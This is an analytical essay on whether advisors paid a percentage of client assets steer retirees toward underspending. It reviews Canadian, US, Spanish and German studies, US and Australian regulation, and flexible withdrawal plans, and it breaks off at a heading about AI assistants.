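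Finke describes a real conflict of interest, and the arithmetic supports him. But he doesn't measure how the fee affects advice. His central question about advisors is rhetorical, and he presents no evidence that clients who pay a percentage spend less than similar clients who pay by the hour. He also says that retirees probably lose much more from underspending than from choosing the wrong kind of fee, but he doesn't estimate either loss.

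Finke's account of what retirees want is also too simple, because it leaves out reserves for care and bequest motives that surveys miss. An advisor fails in his duty only if he lets a client spend less than her own goals call for. Finke's most practical complaint is therefore that many advisors and clients try to preserve assets without first deciding what the money is for.

### Why an advisor might encourage spending anyway

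A percentage fee rises by the same amount whether a balance is larger because of good investments or because the client didn't buy a new kitchen. The fee is usually defended on the grounds that advisor and client both gain when the portfolio grows, but it also rewards the advisor when the client doesn't spend. With a 1% fee on a $1,000,000 account, talking the client out of a $50,000 withdrawal raises next year's fee by $500. To earn the same $500 through investing, the advisor would have to raise the portfolio's return by five percentage points, which hardly anyone can do reliably.

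A better defense is that clients can leave. If the woman spends $40,000 a year, her advisor can expect about $222,000 in fees over 30 years, and he would lose $23,800 of that if she withdrew the $50,000. He therefore gains by talking her out of it only if doing so raises the chance that she fires him immediately by less than about 11 percentage points. If she badly wants the kitchen and is prepared to argue about it, he would be foolish to risk losing the whole account over $23,800.

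Referrals work in a similar way. If a happy client refers one friend with $1,000,000, the advisor gains far more in fees than he loses when the client withdraws money for a kitchen. Many advisors would say they don't make these calculations and simply want their clients to enjoy retirement, and no doubt that is true of some of them.

However, these forces work only if the client minds being told to wait. A client who wants to spend may leave, but one who is nervous about spending may recommend her advisor to equally nervous friends. Competition for clients therefore gives the retirees most likely to underspend much less protection than others.

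Heirs often move inherited money to their own advisors, and the client's advisor then no longer earns a fee on it. This limits how much he gains from slow spending, but he still collects the fee for as long as she lives. It also gives him a reason to get to know her children. If he helps her give $50,000 to her daughter now, he loses the fee on that money but may gain the daughter as a client and later manage the rest of her inheritance.

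Advisors also have a reason to be cautious that has nothing to do with how they charge. A client who runs out of money at 88 can complain to a regulator or sue, but one who dies at 88 with $900,000 unspent can't, and her children are unlikely to. An advisor who charges by the hour faces the same lopsided risk of blame, so he too might tell the woman to put off her kitchen.

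## Whether the fee changes the advice

To find out whether a percentage fee makes advisors discourage spending, a study could compare withdrawals by similar retirees whose advisors charge in different ways. None of the studies discussed here does this, so none isolates the fee's effect on withdrawals. They test how pay affects the products advisors recommend, or how much influence advisors have over their clients' investments. Pay clearly changes some advice, but when researchers reminded planners of their pay in an experiment about retirement savings, the planners moved away from the option that paid them.

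### Why withdrawals are hard to compare

Comparing retirees who have advisors with retirees who don't is misleading, because different kinds of people seek advice. Cole, Meeuwis and colleagues (2025), in *Financial Advisors and Retirees’ Risk-Taking*, used a 1999–2006 survey of Canadian households with investments. Retired households that paid for financial advice had average assets of C$330,000, compared with C$153,000 for those without advice, and were twice as likely to have a graduate degree. In some of the American data, people with more wealth or financial knowledge draw down their savings more slowly. The advised households might therefore spend a smaller share of their savings even if their advisors never mentioned spending.

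Advised retirees can also be less wealthy than other retirees. Cole and colleagues' main data come from two Canadian firms that sold mutual funds to more than 37,000 retired clients between 1999 and 2012. The median client had about C$66,000 with the firm, less than half of the C$154,000 in financial wealth that the median retiree had in a comparable national sample, though some clients probably kept other money elsewhere. Temperament matters too, and wealth data don't measure it. One person hires an advisor because she is terrified of running out of money, and another because she wants somebody to tell her she can afford a long trip.

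Comparing clients who pay a percentage fee with clients who pay by the hour has the same problem. Suppose 100 cautious retirees plan to withdraw 3 percent a year and 100 others plan to withdraw 5 percent. Continuous management is more useful to people who expect to keep a large portfolio for decades, so 70 of the cautious retirees choose a percentage fee, compared with 30 of the others, and the rest pay by the hour. The percentage-fee clients then withdraw 3.6 percent on average and the hourly clients 4.4 percent, even though no advisor has influenced how much anyone withdraws.

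Cole and colleagues partly avoided this problem when they studied a different question, how much of their savings clients hold in shares. Some clients had to change advisors because the old one died, retired or left the business. These clients didn't choose when to switch, so if their investments come to resemble those of the new advisor's other clients, the advisor is probably responsible. The clients' own characteristics explained about 11 percent of the variation in how much they held in shares, and adding the advisor's identity raised this to 46 percent.

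The same method could work for withdrawals if some clients moved to an advisor who charged differently. Advisors at the two Canadian firms may not differ enough in how they charge, since all of them were licensed to sell only mutual funds.

In the Canadian records, clients withdrew an average of C$684 a month from their registered retirement income funds, which require yearly withdrawals. Over a year that would be about 11 percent of the average balance, which is fast. But at least three-quarters of the monthly records have no withdrawals, so a few large ones, perhaps including transfers to other firms, must account for most of the average. Many clients may also take their compulsory amount once a year. Cole and colleagues don't analyze these withdrawals or compare them between advisors.

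They do estimate that advised retirees consume more on average than unadvised ones, but the estimate comes from a simulation. In their model, advice makes people less pessimistic about the stock market, so they hold more shares, earn higher returns on average and can afford to spend more, even after higher fees. The simulated retiree decides how much to spend, and the advisor affects only her beliefs about returns. The model therefore leaves out advisors who talk clients out of withdrawals, and we can't use it to judge whether they are common.

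### An experiment with Canadian planners

Researchers can avoid the problem of who seeks advice by inventing the clients. For *The Quality of Financial Advice*, d'Astous, Gemmo and Michaud (2022) invited 19,469 certified financial planners in Canada to take a survey, and 1,044 completed it. (They report a response rate of about 9 percent, which may count people who started but didn't finish, since 1,044 is about 5 percent of those invited.) Each planner advised on eight imaginary cases, two of which concerned a 70-year-old with C$350,000 in savings and a pension of C$40,000 a year. The client wanted to be able to spend at least C$50,000 a year.

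Planners chose one of four recommendations: put everything in mutual funds, buy an annuity paying $10,000 a year and put the rest in mutual funds, put everything in a segregated fund (an investment fund with insurance guarantees, such as a minimum payment at death), or spend everything on an annuity. In half of the cases, the researchers added a note to both options that included mutual funds, stating that the investment sale "contributes towards your compensation".

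If planners followed their pay, the note should have made the mutual fund options more popular, but it did the opposite:

| Recommendation | Carried the note | Share of all recommendations | Change when the note appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual funds only | Yes | 31% | −8 points |
| Part annuity, part mutual funds | Yes | 43% | −2 points (not significant) |
| Segregated fund only | No | 18% | +4 points |
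| Annuity only | No | 8% | +6 points |

(In their text, d'Astous and colleagues describe a rise in partial annuities, but their table shows a small fall that could easily be chance.)

The share of planners who recommended spending everything on an annuity roughly doubled, from about 5 percent to 11 percent. The share who recommended either of the options with mutual funds fell from 79 percent to 69 percent.

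The note may have put planners on guard. Their professional bodies sent the survey invitations, and many planners could earn continuing education credit by taking part, so the survey may have felt a little like an ethics exam. Each planner also saw the case once with the note and once without it, which made the note easier to spot. They may also have distrusted other attractive features. Planners were 6 points less likely to recommend the mutual funds when the expected return was 10 percent instead of 4, perhaps because they assumed that such funds must be risky.

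The experiment can't show whether this explanation is right. Looking only at the first version each planner saw would help, because they had nothing yet to compare it with. If planners were on guard, the result is reassuring about what they do when somebody points out a conflict, but less informative about an ordinary meeting, where nobody puts a note about the advisor's pay next to the option of leaving the money alone. The planners also had no real money at stake, which is why d'Astous and colleagues suggest that their estimate may be a lower bound. Real pay could attract more recommendations than the note did.

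The note also described an incentive that came from pay for a sale, not from a percentage fee, and it applied equally whether the client put all or only part of her savings in mutual funds. An advisor who charges 1 percent of assets a year would lose roughly $1,500 or $1,600 in first-year fees by recommending the partial annuity, which cost about $152,000 for a man and $163,000 for a woman.

More importantly, the client had already decided how much to spend. Any of the four options could have covered the extra $10,000 a year, since even a 4 percent return on $350,000 is $14,000. The planners didn't have to say whether the client could afford it, which is what the woman with $1,000,000 asks about her kitchen.

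### Planners' real pay and licenses

d'Astous and colleagues also asked planners how they earned their living. About a third said that their pay came mainly from assets under management, and 11 percent had only a salary. This allows a rough comparison of the percentage fee with a form of pay that doesn't depend on what clients hold. When the note appeared, planners with mainly asset-based pay were about 4 points less likely than salaried planners to recommend one of the mutual fund options. The margin of error is wide, though. The true difference could be anything from 15 points less likely to 7 points more likely, so a moderate bias toward keeping money invested could have escaped notice.

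Another result looks favorable to asset-based pay. In a case about a 35-year-old with $5,000 to invest, planners could recommend a life insurance policy, paying off a debt, or either of two tax-favored accounts. Planners whose pay was mainly asset-based were about 12 percentage points less likely than salaried planners to recommend an option the researchers judged inferior.

However, the researchers worked out the best option using each planner's own forecast of the stock market. Planners expected a return of 8 percent a year on average, more than the interest rate on the debt in any version of the case. A planner with an overly optimistic forecast could therefore recommend investing instead of paying off the debt and still count as having given good advice.

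Planners' licenses were more clearly related to their advice. In the retirement case, planners licensed to sell mutual funds were 13 percentage points more likely to recommend only mutual funds, even though all planners were told to assume they could sell any product. With more controls for planners' characteristics, the gap was 19 points. Planners licensed to sell annuities were 15 points more likely to recommend the partial annuity, but 7 points less likely to recommend spending everything on an annuity.

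The researchers didn't assign licenses at random, so planners may have reasons other than pay for recommending what they're licensed to sell. A planner who thinks mutual funds are a good investment has more reason to get a license to sell them, and selling them every day makes them easier to recommend. Planners with mainly asset-based pay were also 38 points more likely than salaried planners to recommend something they had a license to sell. Salaried planners may have fewer licenses, and so fewer chances to recommend a licensed product, which could explain part of that gap.

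One case involved whether to pay off a mortgage, another decision that affects a percentage fee. The client, a woman in half of the versions and a man in the other half, was 70, lived alone and had a $125,000 mortgage and the same amount in savings. The client was worried about paying for long-term care. Only 15 percent of recommendations were to pay off the mortgage, which is reasonable because doing so would have left the client with no savings. Planners with a license to sell mutual funds were 5 percentage points less likely to recommend paying it off and 6 points more likely to recommend investing. After further controls, the difference in mortgage advice nearly disappeared, but the difference in investment advice grew to 9 points.

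### Advice about annuities

American surveys have asked professionals about annuities more often than about spending. Buying an annuity takes money out of the account on which an advisor charges a fee, so reluctance to recommend one could be a sign of the fee's influence. *Do Financial Professionals Recommend Annuities?* (Arapakis and Wettstein, 2023) reports a June 2023 survey by Greenwald Research of 400 professionals, each with more than 75 clients and more than $30 million under management. The funding came from Jackson National Life, an insurer that sells annuities and would benefit if professionals recommended them more often.

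About two-thirds of the professionals had suggested an annuity to fewer than half of their retired clients. One in ten had never suggested one to any of them, and only 12 percent had suggested one to more than three-quarters. Arapakis and Wettstein exaggerate when they write in their introduction that the vast majority rarely recommend annuities, since about a third had suggested one to more than half of their retired clients.

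About 76 percent of these professionals discussed the chance of living to an advanced age such as 95, and more than 90 percent were at least somewhat concerned that clients would use up their savings. Annuities protect against that risk, so it is a little odd that the professionals didn't recommend them more often. A percentage fee could be part of the reason, but the researchers don't break down the answers by how each professional charges. They suggest instead that advisors may have learned that many clients ignore advice to buy annuities. Only 40 percent of those who suggested annuities thought that most of their clients went on to buy one.

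The survey also doesn't measure how many clients *should* have bought an annuity. Some would have been in poor health, already had a good pension, or wanted to leave their money to their children. Advisers who suggest an annuity to 40 percent of clients might be suggesting it too rarely or too often.

When professionals did suggest an annuity, they most often chose a variable annuity with guaranteed income, which keeps an investment account alongside the guarantee. Arapakis and Wettstein point out that it suits clients who want higher returns or hope to leave a bequest. Advisors can also keep earning money from it, so self-interest and good advice would explain its popularity equally well.

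Comparing financial professionals with people who have no clients is more informative. Hurwitz and Mitchell (2025), in *How longevity and health information shapes financial advice*, gave the same imaginary case to 1,151 American financial professionals and 1,195 members of the public. Mr. Smith is 60, single and childless, and dislikes risk. He will retire at 65 with $100,000 in savings and $1,400 a month from Social Security. They asked whether he should keep the $100,000 and use it as he needs it, or exchange it for $500 a month for life.

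The income would be $6,000 a year, compared with $4,000 in the first year under the original 4 percent rule, and Mr. Smith has no heirs. Under the simplest life-cycle theory he should take it, although he would then have no reserve for care. Professionals recommended the income about as often as amateurs did, at 39 percent and 37 percent. If fees made professionals reluctant to let go of savings, they should have recommended it less often.

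Those averages include versions of the case in which Mr. Smith had cancer or other health problems. The effects that Hurwitz and Mitchell report imply that, without extra information about his health or life expectancy, about 53 percent of professionals recommended giving up the savings for the income, compared with about 40 percent of amateurs.

Professionals also took more account of Mr. Smith's health than amateurs did. If he had stomach cancer, professionals were 36 percentage points less likely to recommend the income, which is sensible because he would probably collect it for only a few years. Poor health or a father who died of cancer at 60 lowered the share of professionals recommending it by 12 or 13 points, but had little effect on amateurs.

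This is modest evidence against a strong bias toward holding savings. Professionals know more about annuities, and people who understand annuities are more likely to recommend them, so this knowledge could offset an effect of pay in the other direction. Hurwitz and Mitchell list no control for how the professionals are paid, and some may receive commissions on annuities. The experiment also didn't cover how much Mr. Smith should spend. A professional who tells him to keep the $100,000 might want him to spend it freely or hardly touch it.

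### Evidence that pay changes investments

The best evidence that advisors' pay changes what clients do comes from Spain. *The Effect of Advisors' Incentives on Clients' Investments* (Battiston, Blanes i Vidal and colleagues, 2020) uses an investment firm's internal records from 2015 to 2020. The firm's advisors earned trailer fees, a share of a fund's yearly management fee for as long as a client stayed in the fund. For historical reasons, the share differed between funds and between advisors. In January 2018, when the European investment rules known as MiFID II took effect, the firm gave all advisors the same share on all funds. Some advisors then earned more from a particular fund and others earned less, for reasons unrelated to their clients.

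To see whether clients' holdings followed the change in pay, the researchers compared each client's holdings of a fund before and after 2018, allowing for changes in the client's overall investments and in the fund's general popularity. When an advisor's trailer fee on a fund rose 10 percent, existing clients' holdings of that fund rose 4.9 percent. The shift began immediately and took about eighteen months. Clients whose advisors had no change in pay didn't change their investments, as we would expect if pay was the cause.

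The sums can be small. Suppose a client has €50,000 in a fund and her advisor earns 0.5 percent of it a year, or €250. A 10 percent rise in the trailer fee brings him another €25, though the total across many clients could still matter to him. On average, a client like this would then end up with about €52,450 in the fund. By comparison, the woman who withdraws $50,000 for a kitchen and a trip costs her advisor about $500 in the first year.

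A trailer fee is closer to an ordinary percentage fee than the sales payment in the Canadian experiment is, because it also rises with the client's balance and continues every year. However, the Spanish advisors earned more from some funds than from others, while a flat 1 percent fee depends only on how much stays in the account. Battiston and colleagues therefore measured something closer to the choice of funds than to the decision to keep money invested.

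The paper also found an effect on the total. Clients whose advisors' incentives changed brought more new money to the firm and put a disproportionate share of it into the funds that now paid their advisors more, but they didn't move existing money between funds to match. The effect of pay was about three times as large for new clients, who bring only new money.

It is hard to know what this implies for withdrawals. Advisors may have little influence over money that clients have already placed. But in Spain, existing money had to move for the advisor to gain, while a retiree's advisor gains if it stays where it is, so the same inertia would work in the advisor's favor.

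The effect of pay was larger for Spanish clients who had been with their advisor longer, who had closer social or geographic ties to him, or who said they knew little about finance. Battiston and colleagues estimate that, before 2018, the distorted advice made the average client 6 to 9 percent worse off by their measure of well-being. The threat of losing a client may sometimes restrain an advisor, but it evidently didn't remove the influence of pay at this firm.

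### Sincere belief and self-interest

An advisor who tells a client to wait before spending may be thinking of his fee, or he may believe she should wait. The Canadian retirees with advisors studied by Cole and colleagues held about 70 percent of their investments in shares at 65 and still held about 55 percent at 85. Retirees without advisors held far less, with an average gap of roughly 40 points. Funds that invest in shares generally pay advisors higher commissions, so self-interest is an obvious possible explanation. One way to test it is to look at what advisors do with their own money.

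But retired advisors held nearly the same share of their own money in stocks as clients of the same age. They had no commission to gain from clients and would have suffered any losses themselves. Cole and colleagues conclude that the advisors believed in what they had recommended. They also found that the share of clients' money in stocks rose by about half a percentage point for each year they stayed with an advisor, but their percentage fees didn't rise once the researchers allowed for the extra risk.

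The Canadian planners' survey also suggests that planners' beliefs affect their advice. Planners who owned segregated funds themselves were 13 points more likely to recommend them to the 70-year-old, although no one pays planners to own the funds. But belief and pay can both affect the same advisor. Battiston and colleagues found that Spanish clients' investments followed both their advisors' personal holdings and their pay.

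The evidence on retired advisors concerns the choice between shares and safer investments, so it applies less well to advice on spending. Clients benefit when shares do well, but they don't share in the fees an advisor earns when clients put off spending. Advisors could be sincere in their advice about shares and still let their pay affect their advice about withdrawals.

Advisors do have sincere reasons to be cautious about spending. Nearly all of the American professionals surveyed in 2023 were at least somewhat concerned that clients would run out of money. Advisors seem less likely to be motivated by a wish to protect inheritances, at least in Canada, where about three-quarters of the planners surveyed by d'Astous and colleagues disagreed that parents should set aside money for their children to inherit. An advisor who worries about all of his clients running out of money might give the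 woman with $1,000,000 the same warning as someone with $150,000, even though she needs it much less.

Advisors may also tell clients what they want to hear. When an imaginary client in the Canadian survey asked about exchange-traded funds, which usually have low fees, planners became 9 points more likely to recommend one. In the retirement case, asking about mutual funds made no difference. If advisors do go along with clients' wishes, they will tend to encourage caution in clients who are afraid to spend, whether they charge a percentage or by the hour.

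An advisor's sincerity wouldn't show that the fee is harmless. People can come to believe what is convenient for them, and the SEC's definition of a conflict of interest covers influence that the advisor doesn't notice. The fee could also affect who stays in the business. An advisor who readily helps clients spend will manage less money over time than one who prefers to see balances grow, and may earn too little to continue. The remaining advisors could then all be honest and still be too cautious as a group. None of these studies tests whether this happens.

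Honest advisors can also be wrong. Hurwitz and Mitchell cite earlier research in which advisors persuaded clients to chase past returns and hold expensive funds, as the advisors did with their own savings. A mistaken belief can cost a client as much as a selfish motive, and it might be harder to correct, because an advisor who doesn't think he is biased has no reason to guard against bias.

Cole and colleagues see trust as mostly helpful, because a trusted advisor can keep a nervous client from selling shares after a bad year. But in Spain, the clients with the closest ties to their advisors were the most affected by their advisors' pay. A frightened retiree is probably most easily persuaded that she can afford a new kitchen by an advisor she trusts, and least likely to question that advisor's advice to wait.

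How retired advisors spend their own savings could also help test whether advisors believe their advice about spending. If they withdraw as slowly as clients with similar wealth, health and family circumstances, it would be more plausible that advisors recommend caution simply because they think it is right, though they could still be mistaken. That explanation would be harder to believe if they withdraw much faster. Cole and colleagues compare only how the two groups invested, and don't report how quickly the retired advisors spent their money.

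## Other ways to pay advisors and limit the conflict

Percentage fees have not been proven to change advice about withdrawals, but a client may still prefer an advisor whose pay doesn't fall when the client spends her savings. She can pay for advice in several other ways, though each creates its own incentive for the advisor.

### Five ways to pay

Here is how each kind of pay treats the woman with $1,000,000 who wants to withdraw $50,000 for a kitchen and a trip:

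| How the advisor earns money | What it rewards | What it neglects | Effect of the $50,000 withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage of assets | Keeping and adding to the balance | Spending, gifts and paying off debt | Loses about $500 a year |
| Commission | Selling products | Advice that doesn't lead to a sale | Loses nothing now, but she has less to buy products with |
| Flat retainer | Keeping the client | Extra work on hard questions | No change |
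| Hourly fee | Long consultations | Clients who don't call | No change, or a gain if she pays for advice about it |
| Salary | Whatever the employer uses to decide bonuses and promotions | Whatever the employer doesn't measure | No direct change |

A retainer avoids the obvious conflict, but it takes a larger share of savings as they shrink. At the average subscription of $595 a month, the benchmark household would pay 0.7 percent of its savings in the first year and about 3 percent in year 26, when it has $234,000 left. Some clients would cancel by then, so the advisor still has a slight reason to want their balances to stay high. A percentage fee would be easier to afford in year 26, at only about $1,800, but it would give the advisor little reason to spend time on a client who may need more help than at 65.

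Hourly fees have a different drawback for people who find it hard to spend. A woman who hesitates to buy a new kitchen may also hesitate to pay a planner to tell her she can afford it. She may hardly notice a percentage fee, because it usually comes straight out of the account.

### Commissions and annuities

If the woman puts $300,000 into a variable annuity, a salesperson gets the $18,000 commission at once. An advisor who charges 1 percent to manage the same $300,000, while she spends it on the benchmark schedule, takes until the seventh year to earn as much. So the salesperson gains by selling her an annuity even if she is ill and unlikely to collect many payments, while the advisor gains by talking her out of one even if she is healthy and afraid of outliving her money.

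Commissions also give salespeople a reason to avoid the simplest annuities. *Demystifying Annuity Commissions and Fees*, a guide from an annuity seller, puts the average commission on an immediate annuity at 3 percent. That would be $9,000 on the same purchase, half the commission on the variable annuity. The salesperson might also prefer that she put off the kitchen, since money spent on it can't go into either annuity.

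Blanchett and Finke argue that a one-time commission usually costs retirees less than a yearly fee. Their 2023 comparison covers 45 combinations of investment return, withdrawal and length of retirement. A 1 percent yearly fee was equivalent to a single charge at retirement of 7.6 to 19.3 percent of savings, always more than a 6 percent commission. The equivalent charge was highest for people who withdrew little, earned high returns and had a long retirement.

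The Alliance for Lifetime Income, which annuity companies support, published the comparison through its research institute. It usefully shows that a small yearly percentage adds up, but it counts only the advisor's earnings, not the annuity's other costs. The yearly fee also pays for decades of service, and Blanchett and Finke accept that drawing an income from a portfolio takes more ongoing work than an annuity does. The comparison doesn't show that people who earn commissions give better advice.

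### German clients who changed how they paid

*Switching from commissions on mutual funds to flat-fees* (Meyer, Uhr and colleagues, 2023) studied 699 clients of a German online bank who stopped paying commissions on mutual funds. The "flat fee" that replaced them was a yearly percentage of the client's portfolio, 1 percent below €100,000 and falling to 0.7 percent above €500,000. In return, the bank waived its sales charges on funds, which averaged 2 percent, and passed on to clients the payments it received from fund companies. The study therefore tests a move from commissions to a percentage fee. The bank had considered charging by the hour or by the session, but worried that this would attract only richer clients.

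The researchers matched each switcher with a similar client who kept paying commissions, then compared the two groups for three years before and after the switch. The switchers' portfolios grew by €30,774 more, and their risk-adjusted returns before fees improved by 3.5 percentage points a year. They also talked to advisors about twice more each year. Before switching, they had followed 12.5 percent of recommendations within a week, and this rose by about 39 percentage points. (The paper calls this an increase of 38.9 percent, but the regression measures percentage points.)

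The advisors had no new incentive that could explain these changes. They were salaried employees, the bank assigned them to callers at random, and they recommended similar funds to both groups. Meyer and colleagues think clients trusted the same advice more under the new fee. In a survey, 45 clients who paid that fee rated the advice as fairer and better, though that is a small group.

Clients who paid a percentage built up larger balances, even though the advisors didn't earn the fee and treated both groups alike. Larger balances therefore don't by themselves show that advisors discouraged spending. The extra money seems to have been mostly new investment, which may have come from accounts at other banks or from lower spending.

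The study is a weak guide to retirement spending because only 15 percent of the switchers were retired and the researchers measured portfolios and trades, not spending. The clients also chose to switch, and Meyer and colleagues warn that their results are not a case for banning commissions.

The bank also changed how it calculated advisors' bonuses. In January 2011, it stopped basing them on how much clients traded and started basing them on assets under management. This had no effect on how much clients traded, perhaps because an advisor's variable pay couldn't exceed one month's salary a year. By contrast, when MiFID II changed Spanish advisors' trailer fees, their clients' investments shifted with the fees. Keeping bonuses small may therefore protect clients better than finding the ideal basis for them, although the effect of the German bank's change on withdrawals wasn't tested.

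### What US law requires

Under the duty of loyalty in US law, an investment adviser can keep many conflicts of interest by disclosing them fully and fairly, so that the client can give informed consent. The adviser must eliminate any others. The duty of care also requires the adviser to learn enough about what a client wants to give advice that serves her best interest.

These duties cover the whole relationship with a client, while the equivalent rule for brokers, Regulation Best Interest, applies only when they make a recommendation. This matters for underspending, which often happens because nobody brings it up. An investment adviser who never asks a client what her money is for could be failing in his duty of care, but a broker who says nothing may not have made a recommendation, so the rule may not apply to him.

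In their 2022 bulletin, SEC staff wrote that disclosing a conflict is not enough to meet the duty to act in a client's best interest. They think a firm should reduce or eliminate a conflict that is too complicated for a client to understand and consent to. They also want firms to explain how a conflict could affect the advice and how much money is involved. A firm could disclose the conflict clearly to the woman with $1,000,000 by telling her, "If you withdraw $50,000, we will earn about $500 less next year."

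The best time to tell her about the conflict is when she asks about the kitchen. If she consented to it when she opened the account at 50, she is unlikely to remember it at 70. Even a timely disclosure may do little for a client who is already nervous about spending, because she wants to be told to wait.

SEC staff suggest several ways to reduce conflicts. One is to pay advisors the same for comparable products, but this doesn't help with withdrawals. Another is to check recommendations that earn advisors more. A firm could apply this to withdrawals by recording each request and the advisor's reply, and having someone with no stake in the account review a sample. Those records would also help researchers find out whether the fee changes the advice.

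### What examiners found in 2026

On June 9, 2026, the SEC's Division of Examinations published a risk alert describing problems its staff had found at advisory firms. Examiners give priority to advisers' financial incentives to recommend particular products, services or types of account, and to what advisers tell clients about those incentives (Allensworth, Anderson and colleagues, *SEC Division of Examinations Issues Risk Alert on Investment Adviser Economic Conflicts*, 2026). The alert creates no new legal obligations (King & Spalding, *SEC Division of Examinations Issues Risk Alert on Investment Adviser Obligations*, 2026).

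A fuller summary, Latham & Watkins' *SEC Staff Issues Risk Alert Regarding Investment Adviser Obligations* (2026), describes many problems with uninvested cash. Some firms didn't properly disclose that they earned money from the banks or custodians that held clients' cash. Others told clients that they "may" receive such payments when they already did. Some didn't tell clients that they charged their percentage fee on cash, or how the fee would affect that cash. A retiree who moves $50,000 into cash while she waits for a builder could therefore be paying her advisor to manage money she is about to withdraw.

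Examiners also found billing mistakes. Firms charged percentage fees on holdings their contracts excluded, used the wrong rates, billed inactive accounts and failed to refund clients who left partway through a period they had paid for.

The Latham & Watkins summary mentions no finding about advice on withdrawals. That is weak evidence that such advice is sound, because advice is much harder to check than billing. An examiner can compare a bill with a contract, but a client who decides against a new kitchen after talking to her advisor leaves no obvious trace. A risk alert also describes problems without showing how common they are.

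### Australia's ban on fees for borrowed money

Australia generally bans advisers from charging percentage fees on money that a client has borrowed to invest. *Conflicted and other banned remuneration* (2024), a guide from the government regulator ASIC, explains that the ban is meant to stop advisers from "gearing up" clients, which means using debt to enlarge a portfolio and therefore the adviser's fee.

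Suppose a client has A$400,000 of her own and borrows A$200,000 to invest. A 1 percent fee on the whole portfolio would be A$6,000 a year, but the adviser must subtract the loan first and can charge only A$4,000. The ban covers every kind of borrowing, from credit cards to margin loans. It doesn't apply to brokerage fees, among other exceptions, or if the adviser couldn't reasonably have known the money was borrowed.

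The rule wouldn't stop an adviser from discouraging a withdrawal, because percentage fees on a client's own money remain legal. It also seems to leave out a common form of borrowing in retirement, where a client keeps her savings invested instead of paying off her mortgage. She borrowed to buy a house rather than investments, but the adviser still collects a fee on savings that could have cleared the debt.

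Australian regulators recognize that a fee can reward keeping money where it is. ASIC warns that the wider ban on conflicted pay may prevent companies that sell investment products from advising clients to "increase or maintain" their holdings, because management fees often depend on the amount invested. But that ban exempts fees that clients pay for advice, so an adviser can legally charge a client 1 percent directly, even though this creates much the same incentive.

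Tighter limits once seemed possible. In Money Management's *Did ASIC spell the end of asset-based fees?* (2013), Claire Wivell Plater, managing director of the financial services law firm The Fold, argued that ASIC's new guidance implied that percentage fees were as conflicted as commissions. Percentage fees are still legal more than a decade later. None of the studies discussed here measures whether the ban on charging them on borrowed money has improved advice.

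### Spending plans that adjust

Another approach keeps the advisor's pay the same but changes the plan's goal. A fixed rule such as the 4 percent rule aims to keep a retiree from running out of money. An adjustable plan also tries to raise her spending when her savings can support it.

One simple version repeats the benchmark household's calculation every year, using the current balance and the number of years left. In the first year, the household withdraws $49,533, leaving $950,467. If the rest earns the expected 3 percent after fees, the household can withdraw the same amount the next year. If it earns 13 percent, the balance is 9.7 percent higher than planned (1.13/1.03), and every later withdrawal can rise by the same proportion, to about $54,300. If it loses 7 percent, withdrawals fall to about $44,700.

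Most retirees would dislike yearly changes that large, so planners often soften them. With "guardrails," spending stays the same until the plan drifts too far off course. Morningstar also lists a method from the investment company Vanguard that limits how much spending can rise or fall each year.

Retirees who are willing to adjust their spending can start with larger withdrawals. Morningstar's *What's a Safe Retirement Withdrawal Rate for 2026?* recommends initially withdrawing no more than 3.9 percent of savings for steady spending that rises with inflation, based on a 90 percent chance of having money left at the end of the plan. The most generous flexible methods start at 5.7 percent, according to FA Magazine (2026). One of these is to withdraw a constant percentage of whatever remains. With $1,000,000, a retiree would start at $57,000 a year instead of $39,000.

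However, she may still have money left over even with a higher starting rate. If she withdraws 5.7 percent of her balance each year and earns the benchmark's 3 percent, her spending falls to about $32,000 by year 21, and she has about $417,000 after 30 years. That is nearly as much as the $467,000 she would have if she spent $40,000 a year. The main benefit is that she spends more while she is young enough to enjoy a long trip. Her advisor collects about $191,000 in fees, compared with $222,000 under the $40,000 plan.

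Flexible plans don't always start with higher withdrawals, either. Sagalow (2026), in *Researchers challenge the 4% retirement rule with a 'flexible 3%' alternative*, reports a proposal to start at 3 percent so that savings are less likely to run out over long retirements. A flexible plan can still be very cautious if its designers mainly want to keep retirees from running out of money.

Lifetime income makes the adjustments easier to live with. Morningstar's *The State of Retirement Income* (2025) recommends that people who want the highest lifetime income combine guardrails with claiming Social Security later. If Social Security covers her groceries, a retiree might have to skip a vacation after a bad year in the market, but she could still buy food.

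Researchers have tested these plans against assumptions about markets, which helps estimate how long savings might last. These tests don't show whether a frightened retiree will spend more when her plan allows it, or whether an advisor who charges a percentage of her assets will urge her to.

### Annuities with a yearly fee

Insurers have tried to make annuities more attractive to advisors who charge percentage fees by offering fee-based annuities. Kiplinger's *Fee-Based Annuities May Not Be Your Best Bet* explains that these pay no commission, and the advisor instead charges a yearly fee on the money in them. If the woman moves $300,000 into one, her advisor can still earn $3,000 in the first year, so losing that fee is no longer a reason for him to advise against it.

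The drawback is that the client keeps paying the advisor. Blanchett and Finke describe annuities as needing little attention after purchase, which makes it hard to justify charging 1 percent a year for decades. The idea also works best for annuities that keep an account balance, like the variable and indexed ones that Kiplinger describes. The simplest kind permanently turns the money into monthly payments, leaving no obvious balance to charge a percentage on.

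Advisors have been slow to use these annuities. An industry source quoted in FA Magazine (2025) counted 120 to 150 of them but said that demand lagged behind supply. In the same article, Blanchett blamed the difficulty of fitting annuities into the systems advisors use to build portfolios. Slow sales suggest that the lost fee was only one obstacle, but they don't show whether clients who buy these annuities spend more.

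### Counting unspent money as a cost

Advisors could also tell clients how much they are likely to leave unspent. A typical retirement plan treats running out of money as failure, so a client who denies herself things she wanted and dies with $900,000 counts as a success. A better report would project how much a client will leave, subtract what she wants to keep for care and her heirs from that projected amount, and show how much more she could spend.

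The household that spends $40,000 a year is on course to have $467,000 after 30 years. If it wants $200,000 in reserve for care and $100,000 for the children, the remaining $167,000 has no purpose. Each extra dollar of yearly spending reduces the final balance by about $49, so the household could spend roughly $3,400 more a year and still meet both goals, if returns match the plan.

None of the studies discussed here has tested such a report. Retirees might pay attention to it, since about half of the TIAA-CREF customers surveyed treated their RMD as guidance on what they could afford. A suggested amount based on a client's own goals would be a better guide than one based on tax law.

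The report would do harm if it treated all unspent money as waste. A woman who saves $200,000 for a nursing home and never needs it has still had the protection. Paying advisors according to how much their clients spend would also be a mistake, because advisors would then gain by approving spending that clients can't afford. Even a careful report depends on the size of the reserve, and an advisor who charges a percentage of assets has a reason to suggest a large one. The client could pay a planner by the hour to help her choose the amount, and then ask her regular advisor to work out what she can spend.

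## What the case shows about AI assistants that preserve options

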